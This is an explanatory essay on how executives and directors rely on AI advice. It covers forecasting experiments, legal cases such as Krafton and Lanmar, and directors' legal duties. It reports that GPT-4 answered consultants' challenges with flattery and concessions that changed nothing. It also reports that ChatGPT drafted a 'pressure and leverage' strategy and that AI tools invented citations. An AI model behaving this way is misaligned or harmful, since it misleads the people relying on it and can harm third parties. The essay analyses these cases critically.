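The groups were randomly assigned and began with similar forecasts, so the type of consultation probably caused the $7.31 gap between their shifts. It's less clear how much each type contributed, because no group reconsidered its forecasts without consulting ChatGPT or peers. If reconsidering alone would have raised forecasts by $2, then ChatGPT added only $3.11 and talking to peers took off $4.20.

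The result on accuracy is weaker, despite the number of participants, because they all forecast the same share. An optimistic shift makes everyone less accurate if the price disappoints. If Nvidia had soared, the same $5.11 shift would probably have made the ChatGPT group more accurate. The model was also older and had no live market data, whereas a good tool in late 2026 would look up the current price and the news. The model's optimism fits a test by Chen and colleagues, where GPT-4o's forecasts of share returns were too high on average.

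The measure of overconfidence is also flawed, because someone who copies a price with decimals from a chatbot may be no surer of it than someone who writes down a round number. Neither account gives the prices that ChatGPT suggested, so we can't calculate how much weight executives gave them. They may have fully adopted a slightly higher forecast, or moved a small part of the way towards a much higher one.

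Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the past rise, and its detailed answers may have led executives to value its judgement above their own, which would be automation bias. People in a group may also tone down extreme views for fear of looking naive. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

They recommend using AI first and then debating its answer with colleagues, but they did not test this combination. Other research gives it some support. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups forecast sports results with and without AI agents that joined the discussion. The agents improved forecasts about which team would do better, a subject the participants knew something about, but may not have improved forecasts that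 were largely guesses. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* also describes an experiment in which AI help made people's forecasts more accurate, even though the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The Nvidia result is therefore a good reason not to replace a discussion with a chatbot, but it gives executives little reason to exclude AI from the discussion.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

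A person who doubts an AI-generated answer will often ask the model to justify it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick of what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this. The consultants used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

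GPT-4 usually defended its first answer. When a consultant questioned it, the model produced more statistics in support. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further challenges produced a wider mix of arguments. Its replies would include phrases like "You are correct in your assessment" without any change to the recommendation, so an apparent concession did not mean that the model had corrected anything.

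Walsh puts the number of consultants at 72, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Both may be right, because Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate the model's output, and they could be part of a larger group. More importantly, Walsh doesn't say how many consultants changed their minds because of the model's arguments. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 argued back, but much weaker evidence that it persuaded consultants by doing so.

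Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If there was no correct answer, the model was not necessarily wrong to keep its answer when challenged. A model that changed its answer every time it was challenged would be no more useful, since it would change correct answers too.

The more lasting problem is that asking the same model again provides little new evidence. Its defence comes from the same training and documents as its first answer, so it is likely to repeat the same errors. If the model has misread the Northfield contract, three more paragraphs defending "no fee" should hardly change a manager's mind, whereas reading the relevant clause would settle the matter.

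### Forecasting systems that match professionals

By 2026, the best AI systems had become very good at forecasting, which boards care about. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into a team and compares it with a team of ten professionals. A score below zero means the bots did worse.

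| Contest | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. It doesn't prove that the teams were equal either, but a view of AI forecasting formed in mid-2025 is badly out of date. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says they are close, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

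The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) on the institute's own test. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

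Shared sources are also a problem in part of that test. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, and forecasters are given the market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they were given and that none had reliably beaten it. An AI system and a superforecaster who both stay close to that price will get similar scores, whatever their skill.

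A tie between the best bots and professionals does not mean that any chatbot does as well. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. The bot that won in spring ran several kinds of news search in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs, which is much more than a manager gets by typing a question into ChatGPT. Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer's combined ranking of people and bots.

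Most executives are not professional forecasters, and those in the survey mentioned earlier were badly overconfident about stock market returns. An executive with access to one of the best systems should probably give its forecast a weight well above a half when the question is about public events, such as a competitor's deliveries next quarter. On questions about the company's own affairs, a manager may have decisive information that the system lacks, such as that a large customer is about to leave. The best weight for the system's forecast could then be close to zero until someone adds that information.

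### What is known about directors

None of these experiments measured how much weight sitting directors give to AI advice. The closest study, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* by researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School, compared boards of executives with an AI board. Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot* that the six executive boards and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and discussed the same business case in a two-hour meeting. Human experts and AI assessors then marked each board on eight criteria, including the quality of its decisions, its use of facts and the performance of the chair.

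The AI board did better than the executives on almost everything. Assessors wrote that the executives "hesitated and circled around options" and made little use of the papers. The AI board cited figures from the papers, resolved discrepancies between them and set out next steps. It was weaker on the informal and personal side of governance.

This is a fair warning about how human boards use their papers, but it doesn't show that the AI board's decisions would have turned out better, because nobody carried them out. Assessors judged how the boards reached and expressed their decisions, and a language model is especially good at writing a clear, well-organised argument. Hesitation can also be right when the evidence is thin. The comparison covered only one AI board and one business case. AI assessors may also favour AI work, as the models in Epoch's tests did, but the human experts reached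 a similar verdict, which is harder to dismiss.

In a poll of 500 chief executives mentioned in the same article, 94 per cent thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. That is a low bar, since a chief executive who thought this of only one director in ten would still answer yes.

There is little evidence of what directors do in practice beyond impressions and single cases. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that most directors still see AI as peripheral to their work. If so, directors may rely on AI too little more often than too much, even if most have tried a chatbot.

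The Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes an experiment at a family-owned company whose board consulted an AI system on several decisions. After the system reframed the question about an investment programme, the board approved the whole programme over four years instead of three. "The AI did not pick the speed," said Hutcheson, who recounts the case. "It stopped a 20-year-old memory from picking it." The board rejected the system's view on the company's €600 million reserve. The AI had treated the reserve as money to put to better use, but the directors wanted to keep it so that the family could refuse a takeover or survive a bad year without outside investors.

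## Cases in which decision makers relied on AI or computer output and it went wrong

People in experiments on AI advice usually have little at stake and get the advice only once. Lawsuits provide messier but more detailed evidence, because the parties have to hand over their messages. In the best-documented case so far, a chief executive disliked an answer from ChatGPT and went back to it for a strategy.

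### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's later revenue. The contract left operational control, including the timing of releases, with the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill. Krafton could dismiss them only for a serious reason, such as intentional dishonesty. Lori Will, a judge at Delaware's Court of Chancery, reconstructed what happened next from a three-day trial and more than 1,500 exhibits in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026).

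Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the $250 million limit. In May 2025, its finance team projected that releasing the game *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger a $191.8 million payment, which implies revenue of about $131 million. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million, less than half the projected payment. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase. He thought the company had overpaid and feared the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

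Kim began to explore his options, including dismissing all three. On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout even if it had a valid reason to dismiss them, and that it risked a lawsuit. The contract supports her point about the earnout, because each departure would take $1 million off the revenue that counted and so reduce the payment by at most $3.12 million. Losing all three would therefore have saved at most about $9.4 million out of $191.8 million.

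Kim then asked ChatGPT. He told Park that it had started to answer that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel", and complained that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". Park sent him the clause that gave the three operational control. By then a colleague had also told Kim that the earnout would be hard to escape.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, and it produced a strategy that included a "pressure and leverage package". Under this strategy, Krafton would tell the public that it was protecting quality and fans' trust, lock down the right to publish the game, and prepare material for a legal defence. It would also combine legal and financial pressure with incentives, so that moderates inside the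 studio would push for a compromise.

Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games, to stop it releasing *Subnautica 2*. It also posted a message on the studio's websites falsely saying that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the project again. On 1 July it sent termination letters to all three, on the ground that they intended to release the game too early. In court it dropped that reason and argued that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that these were pretexts.

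The court reinstated Gill, with full authority over the release, but did not reinstate the founders. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, add that it barred Krafton from using the studio's board to bypass him. The court also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of his post, which moved the end of the basic period from 31 December 2025 to mid-September 2026. It left damages for a second phase.

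### Did Kim trust ChatGPT too much?

Some lawyers describe this as a case of trusting AI too much. QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026), an article for Queensland solicitors, says the strategy came from ChatGPT and not from Krafton's lawyers. There is evidence for this. Kim set up the task force because ChatGPT suggested it, and the company then carried out much of the written plan.

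If Kim had simply trusted ChatGPT too much, he would have accepted its first answer. He gave that answer almost no weight and the later plan a great deal, and the obvious difference is that the plan suited him. He had also been considering dismissals before he consulted the model. The summary of the plan in Will's judgment recommends locking down publishing rights but doesn't mention firing the three, which was half of what Krafton did wrong. Krafton's legal department was also involved, and wrote a letter of demands to the founders.

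Kim therefore seems mostly to have been looking for support for a decision he already wanted to make, and to have relied somewhat too heavily on the plan once he had it. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) similarly treats the chats as a sign that the company's real motive was financial.

The two answers also responded to different questions. One was whether Krafton could cancel the earnout, which depends on the contract, so an answer can be right or wrong. The other was what to do if the studio refused a deal. That question takes the goal for granted, so a model can answer it helpfully without considering whether the goal is lawful. Sycophancy may also have played a part, but nobody can check because Kim deleted some of the relevant logs, including the chat with the first answer. His remark that ChatGPT had *started* to answer this way may mean earlier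 replies were more encouraging.

Kim already had both Park's warning and the clause, so the usual advice to check an AI-generated answer with a colleague and against the source document would not have helped. Krafton seems to have had no one who could make Kim respond to the warning before he acted.

ChatGPT's answer was apparently right on the one point where it can be compared with the outcome, so the case does not show that ChatGPT misread the contract. Kim might have tried something similar with the help of an aggressive consultant and lost in the same way. Dhanawade and colleagues note that the judgment sets no new legal standard for using AI, although it shows that a court may read an executive's chats.

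### Two directors and an "HR problem"

In an Australian case, ChatGPT's answer was wrong from the start. Lanmar, a defence consulting firm with about 40 employees, had three directors, Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor. Each controlled a third of the shares through his own company. In early 2025, while the firm was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor became unhappy with how much Landes was contributing. One of them texted that Landes "needs to go". They then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him.

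The New South Wales Supreme Court gave judgment in the dispute, WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber, on 10 July 2026 under the title *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*. According to Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, ChatGPT produced a document called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee. It set out a procedure for handling staff that ended with removing him from daily management, which would make him "more of a passive shareholder". Some of the steps, such as diverting business from Lanmar to companies that excluded Landes, could have led Drebber and O'Connor to breach their duties as directors.

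ChatGPT had answered a question about company law as if it were about employment law. Landes was a director and, through his company, an owner. Australian courts can intervene when the people who control a company treat a shareholder oppressively, which roughly means unfairly in a commercial sense.

It also reportedly cited a clause of the company's constitution (its internal rulebook) that did not exist. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) takes this from a note by the law firm Clayton Utz. Cole and Cooper's longer account doesn't mention the clause, and neither account explains whether the two directors relied on it. A director could easily have caught this mistake by checking the constitution, but correcting it would not have fixed the bigger mistake, which was that the plan treated an owner as a member of staff.

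The bigger mistake was treating Landes as staff. When the other two presented the plan to him, he replied in writing that he was a director, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm after AI-assisted attempt*. They carried on regardless, and over the following months they hired people without him, told the firm's bankers not to speak to him, kept him out of the naval bid, and outvoted him to defer dividends and bonuses.

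Justice Ashley Black found that this was oppression. He wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and that the pair's research "did not extend to taking legal advice". Landes's company wanted the other two shareholders to buy its shares, but the judge rejected both sides' expert valuations and so couldn't set a price. Instead, he appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar together, including those of Drebber and O'Connor, who had tried to push Landes out.

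The pair acted without a lawyer's check. Cole and Cooper argue that a lawyer could have told them to make a reasonable offer for Landes's stake, which might have cured the problem. Cole and Cooper work for a law firm, so they have an interest in saying this, but the judgment supports them. Under it, excluding someone from management may be oppressive when combined with a failure to make such an offer. The pair did make offers from December 2025, but these required Landes to resign and his company to transfer its shares immediately, with payment to follow in instalments.

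Like Kim, Drebber and O'Connor wanted a particular result before they asked ChatGPT. Lawyerly says that they relied on ChatGPT only "in part", and the judge accepted that they may have sincerely believed Landes was underperforming. But someone on Kim's own side had told him that his plan was legally risky, while Drebber and O'Connor seem to have had only ChatGPT's plan and the objections of the man they wanted to remove. Lanmar is therefore the better example of over-reliance.

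The published accounts don't reproduce the prompts. ChatGPT may have chosen the wrong area of law, or the directors may have asked for help with a staff problem and received an answer based on that premise. If they did, almost any solicitor would have asked who Landes was, and a better model might have generated the same question.

### Invented sources in professional work

Professional advice can contain AI errors, because professionals use AI too. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on benefits who don't meet their obligations. A Department of Finance document describes the work as an independent assurance review, which included comparing the code of the framework's IT system with the law and the department's policies.

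Deloitte's 237-page report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Deloitte's reviewers and the department both missed these errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, spotted them and alerted the media. He knew the field well enough to doubt a footnote that few ministers or directors would have questioned, which credited a law professor at his own university with a book on a subject she didn't work on.

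The department published a corrected version in October, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It refunded just over A$97,000, roughly 22 per cent of the contract's original value, which CFO Dive puts at about A$440,000.

The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may well be true, since a false footnote doesn't prove that Deloitte misread the computer code. But it makes the rest of the report harder to trust, because readers normally assume that a report's author has opened the sources it cites, and evidently someone had not done so here.

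On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, filed an emergency motion (a request for a quick court order) in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek reports that the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Nine days after filing, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to the judge and said that the errors included AI hallucinations.

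The firm had rules meant to prevent this. Its letter said that it "maintains comprehensive policies and training requirements", according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* says the firm's standard review process also failed to detect the errors. A director who had asked the firm whether it had an AI policy would have got an honest and reassuring yes. It would be more useful to ask whether someone had opened every case cited in the document.

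The court was protected by an opponent with every reason to look for mistakes, but that was partly luck. The motion asked for *ex parte* relief, an order made without first hearing from the other side, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). A board usually hears only one side, because when managers recommend an acquisition, no opposing lawyers are paid to read their paper and check its references.

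Neither episode shows how often such errors happen. Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed its other filings in the same case and found no more errors that it believed came from AI. There is also no sign that the invented sources led the department or the court to make a worse decision.

### What the Post Office board heard about Horizon

Boards had trouble with unreliable computer output long before language models existed. Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, counted their cash and stock, and Horizon calculated how much they should have. If the count fell short, the Post Office generally demanded that they repay the difference and often treated the shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting.

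Bugs in Horizon caused some of these shortfalls. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on its figures. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters couldn't see Fujitsu's records of known faults. In 2025, the first report of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

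Evidence to the inquiry shows that senior people at the Post Office received several assessments of Horizon, but that not all of these assessments reached the full board.

| Date | Who made the assessment | What it said | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager | Horizon was reliable | The managing director and other executives |
| July 2013 | Second Sight, a firm of outside investigators | No system-wide problem found so far, but two bugs had affected 76 branches | The board, and the public |
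| July 2013 | Simon Clarke, a barrister | A Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence in prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about | The Post Office's lawyers; the chair and chief executive said they did not see it at the time |
| Spring 2014 | Deloitte | Horizon had strong controls | The board |
| Early 2016 | Jonathan Swift, a barrister | The Post Office should investigate further | The chair, who did not share it with the rest of the board |

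The reassuring assessments rested on weak evidence. Ismay told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him for the reasons to be confident in Horizon, not for a balanced account. As with Kim's second question to ChatGPT, the request largely determined the answer. Deloitte worked from documents about how Horizon was supposed to operate and did not test whether it calculated branch accounts correctly. A director who heard "strong controls" from a large accountancy firm could easily have assumed that someone had tested this.

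Clarke's advice was probably the most alarming document, because it cast doubt on evidence that had helped to convict people. He wrote it on 15 July 2013, the day before a board meeting. Susan Crichton, the Post Office's most senior lawyer, was due to present a paper at that meeting, but the chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented it while Crichton waited outside. The directors therefore had no chance to question Crichton, who knew more about the legal risk than anyone else in the building.

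The Post Office also thought about reliability in the wrong way. Horizon processed millions of transactions a day, nearly all correctly, but many of the large shortfalls it reported could still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that one sub-postmaster in a thousand steals in a given year, and that bugs create a large false shortfall in one branch in a thousand. Across 11,000 branches, there would be 11 thefts and 11 false shortfalls. Horizon would be right about 99.9 per cent of branches, but half of the people it appeared to incriminate would be innocent. The directors needed to know how many of the large shortfalls were false, and none of the assessments in the table gave that number.

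In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

Horizon's closest parallel with AI is the way directors were reassured about it. They couldn't inspect the system themselves, so they relied on short statements from people who had mostly not tested it either. But Horizon was not AI, and its bugs can't be used to estimate how often a language model makes mistakes. Much of the harm also came from people, who prosecuted on thin evidence and did not pass on what they knew.

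### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

A failure becomes public only if someone discovers it, wants to expose it and can connect it to a computer. In these cases, that person was always an outsider or an opponent. Boies Schiller took at most nine days, while the sub-postmasters won their ruling about 20 years after Horizon was introduced.

Successful uses of AI, such as a manager getting an accurate contract summary from ChatGPT, must be very common, but they don't lead to lawsuits or news stories. Neely notes that in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case about the board of an Australian casino company, the court accepted that directors now commonly use AI to get through their papers. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing the total number of uses. A hundred known failures would mean a rate of one in a thousand if people had used AI for 100,000 such tasks, and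 one in a million if they had used it for 100 million.

The kinds of error in the known cases are also unrepresentative. An invented court case is about the easiest error to prove, because anyone can search for it and find nothing. If an AI-generated summary of the Northfield contract omits the termination fee, only someone with access to the contract can discover the omission, and a company that does will probably correct its budget without telling anyone. Public cases may therefore overstate the share of AI errors that are invented sources and understate the share that are omissions.

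These cases also involve old models. The Krafton and Lanmar judgments are from 2026, but the chats took place in 2025, and GPT-4o, the model behind Deloitte's tool, came out in 2024. Newer models may still make such mistakes, as Sullivan & Cromwell's motion suggests, but these cases can't show how often.

Under-reliance on AI is the hardest error to find in public records. Kim's refusal to accept the AI's answer, "difficult to cancel", is a rare documented example. Accepting it could have spared Krafton the lawsuit. Outsiders know about the answer only because Kim complained to Park.

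## What the law expects of a director who relies on AI

Neither Krafton nor Lanmar settled how far a director may rely on AI. Krafton was a contract dispute. In Lanmar, the judge found that two directors had oppressed the third, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out that a separate claim that they had breached their duties as directors failed. The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came in March 2026, although the case concerned a casino company and did not involve AI.

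### The Star casino case

The Star Entertainment Group was one of Australia's largest casino operators. In December 2022 the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued 11 of its current and former directors and officers. Part of the case concerned junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos. Star kept dealing with its largest junket, Suncity, despite reports linking it to crime. The rest concerned China UnionPay bank cards. Customers used the cards to gamble, which the card company did not allow, and Star disguised the spending as hotel and other expenses. Customers obtained over A$900 million with these cards between 2013 and 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

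On 5 March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two former Star Entertainment executives had breached section 180(1) of the Corporations Act 2001. It requires directors and officers to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same job at the same company. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had not dealt properly with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's controls against money laundering. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had helped to mislead Star's bank about the cards. Both had failed to tell the board about serious risks. In June the judge fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Both have appealed.

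The judge dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. The Australasian Lawyer headline *ASIC faults Star Entertainment directors over junket and UnionPay failures* could easily lead readers to think the board lost, though it is defensible because Bekier was a director as well as chief executive. The court's summary, which Dundas Lawyers reproduce, also refers to "directors and officers found to have breached" the Act.

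The non-executives won because they had not been in a position to know about the problem. Under settled law, which Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* sets out, directors can rely on managers without checking their work unless they know something that would make a prudent person suspicious, or would know it if they took ordinary care. At Star, some of the relevant facts were in the board packs, but according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, they were sometimes buried in appendices, and the chief executive's reports understated them. Two of ASIC's arguments were also in tension. Seah and Marazita's *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* describes the regulator arguing that executives had kept the board badly informed, and also that the board should have spotted the problem from the same poor information.

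Justice Lee wrote that the board's minutes showed little sustained questioning, even where risks were obvious. ASIC had failed to prove the particular breaches it alleged, but the court did not find that the directors had done their job well.

### What Justice Lee said about AI

The non-executives argued that nobody could expect them to read such long board packs in full, especially when some papers arrived shortly before a meeting. The judge rejected this argument because a board can decide how much paper it receives and when. Its members therefore can't use the volume as an excuse.

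He was following *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 case about the shopping-centre group Centro. Its directors had approved accounts that classified roughly A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on managers and auditors, but Justice John Middleton found that they had breached their duty, because they knew enough about the debts to notice the mistake if they had read the accounts carefully. He expected directors to take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the information they had, not to have "infinite knowledge or ability". Star's directors won largely because, unlike Centro's, they did not know the facts that should have alerted them. Relying on an AI-generated summary that repeated the wrong classification would probably not have helped Centro's directors either.

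Justice Lee then considered AI as a possible remedy for overload. He saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using it, but warned against the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries. A summary does not replace reading, because technology, in his words, "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment". He wrote that any use should be open and that boards would be prudent to adopt a formal policy. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, take openness to mean that managers should disclose how they used AI to write the papers, and directors how they used it to read them.

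None of these remarks was necessary for the decision. Seah and Marazita call them obiter, the legal term for a judge's passing comments, which don't bind later courts. ASIC sued on 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so the directors could not have used it during the events in question. Justice Lee also advised that a policy would be "prudent", but a board without one has not broken the law for that reason alone.

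Lawyers will quote the remarks anyway, because there is little else to quote. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) says there are no specific legal rules on directors' use of AI, and warns that anyone who relies solely on a summary runs a significant risk of liability. It also says that current models are particularly weak at reasoning and judgement. That described the leading models poorly when the paper appeared in August 2026, but the warning doesn't depend on it, because the duty belongs to the director however good the model is.

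A court is likely to treat a director as having received a clear warning in a board paper, even if the AI-generated summary left it out. This is hard on a director who has four hours to read 220 pages. The safest response is for the board to insist on shorter papers, as the judge also wanted.

### Whether an AI system can be a director

An AI system cannot be a director in Australia because the Corporations Act allows only an individual aged at least 18 to be one, as Bell notes in his May 2026 lecture. Nor can it be a shadow director, someone who has no formal seat but whose wishes the board habitually follows. A company can be a shadow director because the law treats companies as persons, a status it does not give software.

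Bell asks who should be responsible if an AI system did come to have that much influence. It might be the supplier or the company that uses the system. He leaves this open, along with most of the lecture's other questions, of which there are about 30, and explains that a sitting judge may have to decide some of them in court. His views carry weight, but they do not have the force of a ruling.

Some scholars expect the law to change. Bell quotes Martin Petrin's prediction that a single program will eventually take over the work of both directors and managers. Other academics reply that such forecasts compare an imaginary, perfect technology with real, flawed boards. For now, human directors remain responsible for the decision, whatever title the company gives its software.

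### One factory closure under Australian law

Suppose the manufacturer considering closing a factory is an Australian company. Grant, a non-executive director, asks an AI tool whether to go ahead. The tool's answer is that the company should close the factory and that no fee applies for ending the Northfield agreement. Grant votes for closure without asking anyone to check the contract, and the company has to pay an unbudgeted £4 million. ASIC then sues her for failing to take reasonable care. She could look for protection in three parts of the Act.

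**Delegation.** Section 198D lets a board delegate its powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person". An AI tool is not a person, so the board could not lawfully let it decide whether to close the factory. The board could delegate the decision to the head of operations, who might then use the same tool. Under section 190, Grant would be responsible for his decision as if the board had made it, unless she had good reason to believe that he was reliable and competent and would respect the duties of a director. To rely on that exception, she would also have to make any inquiries the circumstances called for.

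Bell asks whether "reliable and competent" means good at the task, good at using AI, or both, and whether a lawful delegation becomes unlawful if the manager simply passes the question to an AI system. He answers neither question, but says a director would have to justify trusting such a manager, given what people now know about AI's weaknesses. Being good at the task and being good at using AI are hard to separate in practice. A head of operations who can't tell when a contract summary needs checking is not competent to close a factory, whether a model or a trainee wrote the summary.

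**Reliance on advice.** Section 189 is more useful to most directors because it covers information as well as decisions. It presumes that a director's reliance was reasonable if the information came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or committee, and the director acted in good faith and assessed it independently. The other side can still prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

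Grant's AI tool is not one of those people. The table shows how the section might apply if she had received the recommendation in other ways. Courts have not ruled on these situations, so the middle column is an interpretation of the section in light of Bell's lecture.

| How Grant gets the recommendation | Does section 189 protect her? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| She asks an AI tool | No | No human gave the advice |
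| The finance director uses AI, checks the contract and signs the paper | Probably | She must still assess the paper herself |
| The finance director pastes in an unchecked answer | Doubtful, especially if she knew | Whether he "prepared" the advice, and whether she had good reason to think him competent |
| A lawyer uses AI to search the contract, then gives a written opinion | Probably | Her belief in the lawyer's competence may have to include responsible use of AI |

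Bell doubts that a director can independently assess an AI-generated answer when neither the data nor the reasoning behind it can be inspected. This objection is weaker for the Northfield fee, because a lawyer can read the clause and tell Grant whether "no fee" is correct, so she doesn't need to know how the tool arrived at it. The objection would be much stronger if the tool had forecast the factory's 2031 sales, because Grant would have no clause to check the answer against.

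Even if Grant cannot use section 189, ASIC would still have to prove that a reasonable director in her position would have done more. That might not be difficult here, because a £400 check would have prevented a £4 million mistake.

**The business judgment rule.** Section 180(2) protects directors who make a business decision that turns out badly. The director must:

- act in good faith and for a proper purpose
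- have no material personal interest in the matter
- be as well informed as the director reasonably believes to be appropriate
- rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests

Under current case law, the director has to prove all of this. Grant probably meets the first two conditions. The last is easier to meet than it looks, because an earlier case held that a belief can be rational even if the reasoning behind it is unconvincing, provided there was some arguable reasoning. Grant can show such reasoning if she can explain that the factory had lost money for three years and that its main customer was leaving, even though one of her premises was false, but not if she can say only that the tool recommended closure. Bell thinks it "must be extremely doubtful" that the rule protects a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation.

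A director who looked only at the tool's answer may find it harder to show that she reasonably believed she was well enough informed. The business judgment rule also protects her only if she made a conscious decision. Bekier tried to use the rule to defend his handling of the junkets and failed because, by his own account, he had not considered the matter.

Gilbert + Tobin argues that the opacity of AI makes it "near impossible" for a director to prove the necessary reasoning. That seems too strong, because the court would examine Grant's reasoning, and nothing about the tool prevents her from recording why she agreed with its answer. The firm accepts that the rule may protect a director who treats AI as one source among several and can show her own assessment.

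In *Inspired Medical v S Mohindra* (2026), the Supreme Court of Queensland refused to accept a ChatGPT answer as evidence of what "medical centre" meant in a lease, partly because nobody knew how accurate the answer was. Gilbert + Tobin see this as a sign that AI is unlikely to count as an expert. The case only modestly supports that view, because the meaning of the lease was for the judge to decide, and directors consult many sources that a court would not admit as evidence.

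### Delaware, Britain and South Africa

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on information from officers, employees, board committees, or outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), by the American law firm Goodwin, argues that raw AI output doesn't qualify for this kind of protection, because a director can question a human adviser, who has professional duties and a reputation to lose. Company records also go through internal controls that a chatbot's answer usually hasn't been through. On this reading, Grant would be no better protected in Delaware than in Australia if she had asked the tool herself.

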